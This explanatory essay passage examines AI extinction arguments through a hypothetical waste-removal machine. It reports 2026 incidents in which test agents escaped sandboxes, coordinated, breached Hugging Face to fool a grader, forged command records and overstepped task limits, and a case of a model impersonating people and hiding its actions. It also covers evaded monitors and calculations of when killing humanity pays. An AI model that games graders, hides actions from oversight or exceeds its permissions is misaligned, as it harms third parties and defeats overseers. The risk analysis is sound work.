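In a hypothetical example, a city needs ten refuse trucks, and three agents each place the order many times. An agent's bias is the distance between its average order and ten. Its variance is the average squared distance between its orders and that average. Incoherence is again the share of the error that comes from variance.

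| Agent | Trucks ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B have the same error, but A resembles a machine with the wrong goal, while B is unreliable. If the city averages four separate orders from B, the variance falls from 16 to 4, but averaging A's orders changes nothing.

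Hägele and colleagues asked models each question at least 30 times, and the leading models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. When a model reasoned for longer in some attempts at a question than in others, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different response almost every time. A model with a firm goal of staying on should have been more consistent.

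Drift matters for a machine that has to keep one goal for years. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its goal each day, and never returns to it after drifting, it has about a 16 per cent chance of still having the goal after five years (0.999^1,825). With a 99 per cent chance each day, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of keeping the goal for one year.

The figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent never returns to its goal. An agent that reread its written orders every morning could recover from the previous day's drift, and several copies could check one another. Hägele and colleagues point out that such corrections are harder in the real world than on an exam, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Still, companies that want agents to finish long projects have good reason to build in corrections, which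 would work equally well when the agent's orders are bad.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks with known right answers and, in their view, properly chosen targets, whereas in the waste scenario the target itself is wrong. They worry that when developers train models on a badly specified objective, better models will make fewer random errors, and most of the remaining errors will be consistent ones. Their results are evidence that 2025 models were poor at holding any aim over a long task, but they don't show that more capable models would hold a better one.

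### The first two steps

Step 1 holds for current models in a weak form. They adopt a goal stated in a sentence, pursue it for the length of a task, and sometimes use methods nobody asked for. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether a model would keep an assigned goal for months, or return to it after the user had moved on.

The tests refute one version of the objection to step 2, that training reliably makes models put human life above a task. Most of the models in the server-room test were willing to leave a man to die, and GPT-5.6 shot a protester over a parcel. But the waste scenario requires a goal that outranks everything in every situation, and what these models did depended on the character's name, a sentence in the prompt or whether they had a way to decline. Other models, trained by broadly similar methods, did not shoot the protester.

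The tests also involve only one or a few victims. A model that would shoot one protester in a simulation might still refuse a plan to kill billions. None of these experiments measured whether a model's reluctance, h in the off-switch calculation, increases with the number of deaths.

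## What did the agents that left their test environments in 2026 show?

The blackmail and delivery-robot experiments used invented settings, where no real person could be harmed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Other companies and researchers then reported smaller cases of agents going beyond the limits of their tasks.

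### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified weakness and has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in this test, away from one another.

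Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. On July 8, a stuck agent found a way to leave notes for the others in a shared service for installing software, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there.

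The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On July 10, an agent found and shared working Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents discovered flaws that let them run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under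 13 hours, they went from one such foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems, and they copied private data and code.

The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped them, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI received a security alert about different activity on July 19. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The next day, OpenAI connected the alert to the attack and shut the test down.

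OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May, staff saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. In late June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

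### What were the agents after?

OpenAI's first statement said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Its technical report likewise says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool the grader, and hoped that files at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

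The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60 per cent, the main reason was to understand or obtain the grader, and for roughly 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents gave several reasons, and the two main ones overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could help with either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that many agents were still attacking days after they had the right flag, because of what they thought the grader required.

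So the two accounts differ in emphasis, but in both the agents were trying to pass a test. The percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made those classifications, was also the second model involved in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

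The agents were also wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and breaking into another company did not raise their score.

A machine that pursues only a high score can still do a lot of damage to people who have nothing to do with its task. The agents tried to forge their results, and some learned to make the record of their work show one command while they ran another. Their search for a convincing forgery led them into Hugging Face's servers. This weakens the argument that the waste scenario is less plausible because such a machine would forge the figures and leave people alone.

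OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social-media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

### How far did scruples go?

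The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation and ran the code, although the third agent had no authority to approve it.

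A few agents held back. Some read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One kept using stolen login details but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A fellow agent vetoed the email because it would have manipulated a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

In the off-switch calculation, an agent with an h of zero would have had no reason to hold back. These agents behaved as though h was above zero but usually too small to matter. None of them told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling one.

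The number of agents that refused is hard to interpret because most of those that didn't attack never used the board, and so never faced the choice. At least tens of thousands of agents were running, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

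### The missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the test without several protections that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests were off. The agents also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI wasn't running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on this test either. It says the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

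After the attack, OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company's preliminary result was that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This fits the experiments in which a sentence in the prompt changed how often models misbehaved, and it is a good reason not to expect the same conduct from an ordinary chatbot. It also means that the restraint came largely from instructions and software an operator can leave out, and someone who wanted the waste machine to be as effective as possible might do so for the same reason OpenAI did.

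### Other agents, other tasks

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

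These models didn't have to break out in the same way. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Their conduct is therefore weaker evidence about motive than that of the OpenAI agents, some of which wrote that they were attacking a real third party. But it does show that a model can do real damage while assuming it is in a simulation.

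In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol. The news agency Anadolu reported that in the most serious case, Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get access to a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. The institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

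Cases that began with a harmless request are closer to the waste scenario than hacking tests, where agents are meant to hack. In October 2026, a research group called Swarmchasers described one such case, involving a fleet of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. According to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint, they tried to get round a map service's protections against bots and probed protected systems. The researchers found no sign that the agents had got into private systems or coordinated with one another in real time. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models.

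The other case reportedly involved an ordinary customer, an Australian man who asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, reserved further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's place to move the man up the waiting list.

### Compared with the waste scenario

The Pilates booking resembles the waste story on a small scale. Someone gives an everyday order that doesn't call for harming anyone, the agent carries it out in a way its owner would not have chosen, and a stranger loses out because they were in the way.

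The agents' motive was closer to the paperclip maximizer's, though. Hugging Face mattered to OpenAI's agents only as a possible source of information, and the cancelled gym customer was an obstacle. None of these tasks gave an agent a reason to want fewer people, so the cases are more relevant to the general worry about instrumental goals than to the danger of telling an AI to remove waste.

Some of the OpenAI agents did pursue the expected kinds of instrumental goals. They collected passwords, computing resources and access to systems that might be useful to any of them, often without a clear idea of how. But they didn't reliably protect themselves, as Russell's coffee robot would while it was still trying to fetch the coffee. Several tried experiments likely to crash their own run or ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. One with a large remaining budget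 hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero and went ahead.

The waste story usually involves a single machine, but a group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and signed important messages to prevent impersonation. When the agent that had started the board was running low on its budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. A project could therefore continue after the agent that began it stopped, so switching off one machine might not end it. The group was also disorderly. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

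There is no evidence that any agent kept an aim of its own after its task was over. If anything, their aims shifted while they were still working. One said it had started with a hacking exercise and "diverged into swarm" activity, and others took on goals from strangers on the board. The information they left behind did last. On July 19, agents running a different model found access keys left by the earlier ones and used them to regain control of a system. These agents had their own test to pass and didn't need the earlier agents' goals. A machine that had to keep reducing waste for decades would need either a much steadier aim or a supply of successors with the same orders.

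No agent tried to kill anyone, but this is only slightly reassuring. The incidents involved a hacking test, a zoo and a Pilates class, and killing someone would not have raised an agent's score in any of them. We therefore can't infer from these incidents how the agents would have acted if it had.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the agents had pursued their objectives in ways their operators didn't intend. He warned against calling every such case "rogue AI". The science-fiction scenario, in which a machine rapidly becomes more intelligent until people can no longer control it, "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass", he said. He also suspects that AI companies are advertising their products' power when they publicise these incidents.

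Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, takes them more seriously. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, much as Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" in 1960. He says people could take the first case for a publicity stunt, but similar behaviour is now "happening everywhere".

Thickstun is right about the runaway machine. None of these agents made itself more intelligent, and people shut them down once they understood what was happening. His suspicion about publicity doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was.

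Schneier's "everywhere" needs some qualification too. Five of the incidents involved the test environment of one contractor, Irregular: all three of Anthropic's, a breach by a Meta model, and another case in which OpenAI models reached the internet. These are separate evidence about how models behave, but not about how often test environments fail. The Tencent and Pilates cases support his argument more because they happened elsewhere and began with requests that had nothing to do with hacking.

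Part of the disagreement is over what "rogue" means. The agents also broke into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Modal's technology chief spoke of "the rogue agent". The programmer Willison (2026) classes the same events as "accidental cyberattacks". A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers, uses "rogue" for an agent that acts outside its task, often through other people's websites. She said that if she asked an agent for her bank balance and forgot to give it her login details, it shouldn't respond by hacking the bank.

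By her definition, the OpenAI agents went rogue. If the word implies malice or a wish to be free of people, they didn't, as far as anyone has found. OpenAI didn't intend what happened, but "accidental" is also misleading, because the agents chose their targets and persisted for days, and many had written that they were out of bounds. The waste machine would also lack malice, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to its victims. Jacqui Muller, a computer scientist in South Africa, told ITWeb that she worried less about whether the AI had wanted to launch an attack than about its ability to do so without anyone directing each step.

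### What remains of the objection about agency

OpenAI's agents made plans, revised them when they failed, recruited helpers and kept going for days, and no person had asked for any of it. Their behavior contradicts the general claim that current systems lack agency. A critic can still say that current systems show agency mainly in work done through computers, and that OpenAI had given these agents unusually large budgets and fewer restraints than normal.

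The incidents also weaken the objection to step 2, since real agents put a test score above the rights of a company they had no conflict with. But breaking into servers and copying data is far less extreme than killing a person, and some of the same agents balked at sending an unwelcome email. The incidents also took place entirely on computers, so they provide no evidence about whether an agent could act against people in the physical world, which would take far more than a stolen password.

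## What would a system need in order to kill everyone?

OpenAI's agents harmed a company whose servers they could reach over the internet. The machine in the waste scenario has to reach every person on Earth, including people who have never used a computer. Reaching everyone is step 4, and it is much harder than causing a disaster.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who warn of "doom" from AI mean extinction, while others also use the word for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat these as separate outcomes and argue that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. If a disaster destroyed the world's governments and power grids, something else would still have to kill the survivors, who would be spread across the planet and depend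 on modern industry to different degrees.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The calculation is simple:

survivors = population × (1 − share killed)

Killing 99.9999 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 8,300 alive. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population, though survivors scattered around the world would first have to find one another.

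Estimates of the risk need the same care. Adapting a formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, the chance of extinction through a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) × P(no survivors, given a catastrophe)

To use invented numbers, if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 per cent, and one in a hundred such catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would be 0.1 per cent. The real numbers are hard to estimate from history. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the academic literature, concludes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

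### RAND's three cases

In May 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, so the study is about steps 4 and 5.

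On nuclear weapons, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding rests partly on the safeguards around the weapons, but an Associated Press story, Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), points out that RAND vouched for these only "at present". They could weaken if governments gave AI models a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. The finding also rests on the limited number of warheads. All 12,000 or so in the world would most likely leave some people alive, so RAND would expect a failure of the safeguards to cause a cataclysm but not extinction.

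RAND took pandemics more seriously. It couldn't determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to killing everyone is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the attacker would have to find a way to reach them.

The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. RAND judges that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that were still habitable, but that a deliberate effort to make the whole planet uninhabitable could. RAND calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

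RAND's findings weakened the hypothesis but did not refute it. RAND couldn't tell whether a pandemic would reach everyone, and it didn't see why heating the planet would require an AI. It also assessed the three dangers mostly one at a time. RAND acknowledges that an attacker might combine them and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, so assessing them separately probably makes extinction look somewhat harder than it would be.

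### What the machine would have to have

From these cases, RAND drew four requirements for an AI that could cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. But meeting one requirement can make another easier to meet. According to RAND, an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to do physical work. A machine with enough robots would have fewer people to deceive, and if the robots could also repair power stations, it could carry on after everyone was dead. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, the president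 of MIRI, says the point of no return comes when robots can build energy infrastructure and the factories that make more robots. He thinks people may then no longer be able to turn the AI off.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such accounts skip over the physical work. He told the same reporters that having a design is far from having a weapon, because manufacturing can fail at any stage. Some weapon designs are already public, and he credits laws, policing and control of supplies with keeping the weapons rare. This is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent system could control physical systems, but it is less reassuring if people have already put that system in charge of factories.

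Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument for catastrophe Thorstad examined, describes the dangerous system itself more than its position in the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he is concerned with systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives his definitions in full. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

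A chess program plans, but it models only the board. A strategically aware system that ran a city's refuse collection could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also use those predictions to choose its plans, rather than only being able to answer questions about them. Carlsmith says strategic awareness comes in degrees.

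Carlsmith's three properties and RAND's four requirements concern different outcomes. Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently losing power, so his system doesn't have to aim at extinction or outlast the people who maintain it. It could also have all three properties without having any weapons or factories. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that a system may excel at science and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it.

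### Could it happen by accident?

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios "could happen by accident". Someone would have to pursue isolated survivors after society had collapsed, or keep an enormous industrial project secret, and it is hard to see how anyone could do either unintentionally. But in the same article he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". These remarks are compatible because the machine would have to kill deliberately, but its aim could still be the result of a human mistake.

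In the waste scenario, the machine adopts extinction only as an instrumental goal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that argues for regulating AI, similarly describes the biggest threat as an AI that will "parenthetically wipe us out" while it pursues something else. An AI could therefore meet RAND's requirement of an extinction objective without anyone having given it that objective.

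But an instrumental goal is less likely than a final one to lead to extinction, because a machine pursues it only as far as it helps. In the worked example, killing 99.99 per cent of people would cut waste by about 99.99 per cent and score 99.99 points. The 830,000 survivors would throw away roughly 270,000 tonnes a year at today's average, compared with more than 2.5 billion tonnes now. Finding and killing them could add at most 0.01 points, and the machine might lose more than that if the search produced waste. A machine with extinction as its final goal would not have this reason to stop.

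Whether the machine could leave survivors also depends on the period its score covers. If the survivors' numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8.3 billion people again after about 930 years. A machine scored only on the next ten years of waste could ignore them, but one scored on all future waste could not, because almost all of its gains would eventually be lost. If the order were for zero waste, with no credit for coming close, even a machine scored over a short period would have a reason to kill the last household.

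Plan C, in which the machine persuades people to stop having children, also depends on convincing everyone. If one person in 10,000 refused, about 830,000 people would be left to continue the species, and they would be the ones who most wanted children.

### Extinction that nobody intends

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI might kill everyone. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, a slightly lower bar than extinction. They sort the possibilities by who intends to kill: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, an AI, or nobody. The waste scenario would count as intentional in this scheme, because the AI intends to kill people even though its owner doesn't.

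In one story of unintentional omnicide, language models take over business correspondence, humanoid robots become common, and some countries grant robots legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce in fleets and soon become the main producers and consumers, while people become a poor minority with few votes. Covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines then pays better than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse in some regions. Within a few years of the farming industry's end, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects. The robots kill some violent protesters, but nobody in the story aims to kill humanity.

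This is consistent with Vermeer's remark, which was about RAND's own scenarios. Each begins with weapons or an attack on the climate, and survivors can hide from at least some of these. In the story, the machine economy takes over the land people live on, so hiding would help much less.

Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility and give no probability for it. It requires people to let robots own their earnings, hold office and abolish farming, and to miss every chance to reverse these decisions while they still have the votes. The ending leaves open whether a few remote communities survive. The story does show that extinction doesn't logically require machines that aim for it, as long as machines control enough of what people need to live and have no reason to leave them any of it.

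### A system already in control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND tested whether each method could kill everyone directly, although those who take power by force seldom kill all of their subjects. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The dead were about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Observatory treats that as the share of deaths required for loss of control. Once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

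The Rotterdam figure is a poor measure of how many people an AI would have to kill to take over, because it leaves out the soldiers who died fighting before the surrender. The Dutch also gave up because an army had already invaded them, and an AI would first have to assemble something that people feared as much. One commenter also complained that the post changes the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of causing extinction.

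But the point about time is serious, because RAND's main obstacles apply to a quick killing. Isolated communities are hard to reach during a collapse, when infrastructure has failed, but a system that governed the world could search for them over decades with its power stations running. It would no longer have to hide its actions, and it could order people to do what it once had to trick them into doing. The main difficulty would then be taking control, which would itself require physical power, helpers and secrecy.

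Control would also change what the machine has to gain from killing. A paperclip maximizer would lose one of its two motives for killing people once they could no longer interfere with it. A waste machine with control could ration packaging and force everyone to recycle, so the harmless plan might cut waste by 95 per cent instead of 60. A machine with a fixed target might well stop there. A maximizer would still prefer to eliminate the remaining 5 per cent if it was almost certain to succeed, and with unlimited time it could do so through Plan C, by forbidding births.

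The Observatory also objects that a much cleverer system would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Stuart Russell makes a similar point in an AFP report, Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, where he compares us to chimpanzees trying to list the ways humans could wipe them out. He stressed that such fears do not concern current systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer objects to arguments of this kind, calling predictions of extinction "prophecies" that rest on "critical untestable assumptions". RAND's failure to find a workable plan doesn't rule out one that nobody has thought of, but the possibility of an unknown plan isn't evidence either, because anyone could suggest one for almost any disaster. The argument about control is better because it doesn't rely on unknown technology.

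### Who would keep the machine running?

AI needs people to supply its power and repairs, and RAND expects that the infrastructure that provides them "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. How much this protects us depends on what the AI would still have to do after everyone was dead.

Suppose that an attempt to kill everyone is certain to succeed, and that the machine then has a probability s of being able to run without people. If people live, recycling cuts new waste by 60 per cent, as before, and the machine has time to clear all existing waste. "Rid the world of waste" could mean cutting new waste, clearing existing waste, or both. In the last row of the table, new waste counts for 60 points and existing waste for 40.

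| Order | Score if people live | Score if people die | Killing scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear existing waste | 100 | 100s | Never |
| Stop new waste | 60 | 100 | Always |
| Do both | 76 | 60 + 40s | When s is above 0.4 |

A machine that only has to clear existing waste would gain nothing by killing people and would put its electricity supply at risk. It could still come to treat people as a threat, because they might switch it off. If there were a 10 per cent chance of that happening at the start, its score with people alive would fall to 90, and killing them would score higher only if s were above 0.9.

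A machine with both jobs also has a reason to wait, because it does better with people alive as long as it relies on their power stations and repair crews. It changes its plan when s passes 0.4. Another story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* follows the same order. Two AI systems win a global war with help from human allies, then give the survivors pleasant lives while building a robot economy that can run without people. They kill the survivors only when that economy is complete.

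The machine that only has to stop new waste is the exception, because it doesn't need to survive to achieve its goal. It would succeed even if the power failed a minute after everyone died. Its owner therefore couldn't count on it to spare the people who keep it running.

However, the table assumes that the killing succeeds, which might depend on the machine's survival. If the power failed while isolated communities were still alive, nothing would be left to kill them unless the harm continued by itself, as it would in RAND's climate case. A machine that counted only the next ten years of waste might accept this, since the survivors would produce almost none in that time, but one that counted all future waste could not, because the survivors would eventually repopulate the Earth. That machine would have to keep running until everyone was dead, so it would have a strong reason to leave people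 alone until it could run without them.

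## Which of these requirements do current systems meet?

The waste machine would have to plan for years, get into computer systems, persuade or trick people into helping it, command weapons or factories, and keep running without the people who maintain it. Researchers have tested current AI models closely for some of these abilities and hardly at all for others. An ability counts as present here if models have shown it at roughly the strength the scenario needs, and partial if they have shown a weaker or narrower form. It counts as absent if current systems clearly lack it, and unmeasured if nobody has run a test that could tell.

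RAND's first requirement, the objective of causing extinction, concerns what a system would pursue rather than what it could do. It is largely unmeasured. None of the simulated tests ran long enough to reveal a goal lasting months, and METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was still exploring how to test whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions in practice.

### Kinds and degrees of agency

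The objection that today's models lack agency assumes that a system either has agency or doesn't. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, surveys conflicting definitions, under which the same machine can be an agent by one and not by another. One definition requires an agent to be something like a living thing, which maintains its own boundary and has its own conditions for staying in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros applied that standard and concluded that language models are not agents. Floridi and Sanders instead look for interaction with the surroundings, autonomy and adaptability, which all come in degrees. OpenAI's agents would fail the first test and do rather well on the second, but the data Hugging Face lost would be the same under either definition.

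Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation is a collective, legal, non-human agent, and lawyers readily accept that. A single AI system would be an individual, non-human agent, and Fourie considers both the legal and moral versions of this controversial. The requirements for moral agency are harder to meet, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI meets them.

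The waste machine doesn't need to be able to sign a contract or deserve blame in order to kill people. An argument that language models are not moral agents may help us decide who should be held responsible for the damage they do, but it doesn't affect whether a plan would work.

The degree of a system's agency matters more here than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is an agent. Fourie cites work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe a system by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change in the world), the complexity of its goals and the range of its abilities. By that description, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had great autonomy for several days and great efficacy on computer networks. They had almost no efficacy anywhere else, and that difference determines whether they could have killed anyone.

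### Planning for hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a model can work unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate. Most reports use the 50 per cent horizon. METR gives models software tasks that people have also attempted, and fits a curve that can be written as

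chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR called the result "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Even the lower bound is longer than a working day, so models can clearly keep track of a task for more than a few minutes.

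The exact number is not very reliable, though. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guessed than measured. In a November re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

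Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI models. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

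Another objection is that succeeding half the time is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the main problem with these systems has always been reliability, and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent success. The formula can give a rough estimate. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours. If its 50 per cent horizon was exactly 16 hours, b is 1, and the same curve puts 95 per cent success at tasks of about 50 minutes and 99 per cent at about 10 minutes. These are extrapolations, and the flat stretch that Fithian found is a good reason to doubt the 99 per cent figure. Still, a system that must avoid mistakes has a far shorter horizon than the headline figure.

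METR has since added harder tasks, which are far longer and in some cases open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a press account of it. Models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the answer but did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But this weakness is shrinking. In evaluation design, models were "clearly below" the bar a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar".

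### From hours to years

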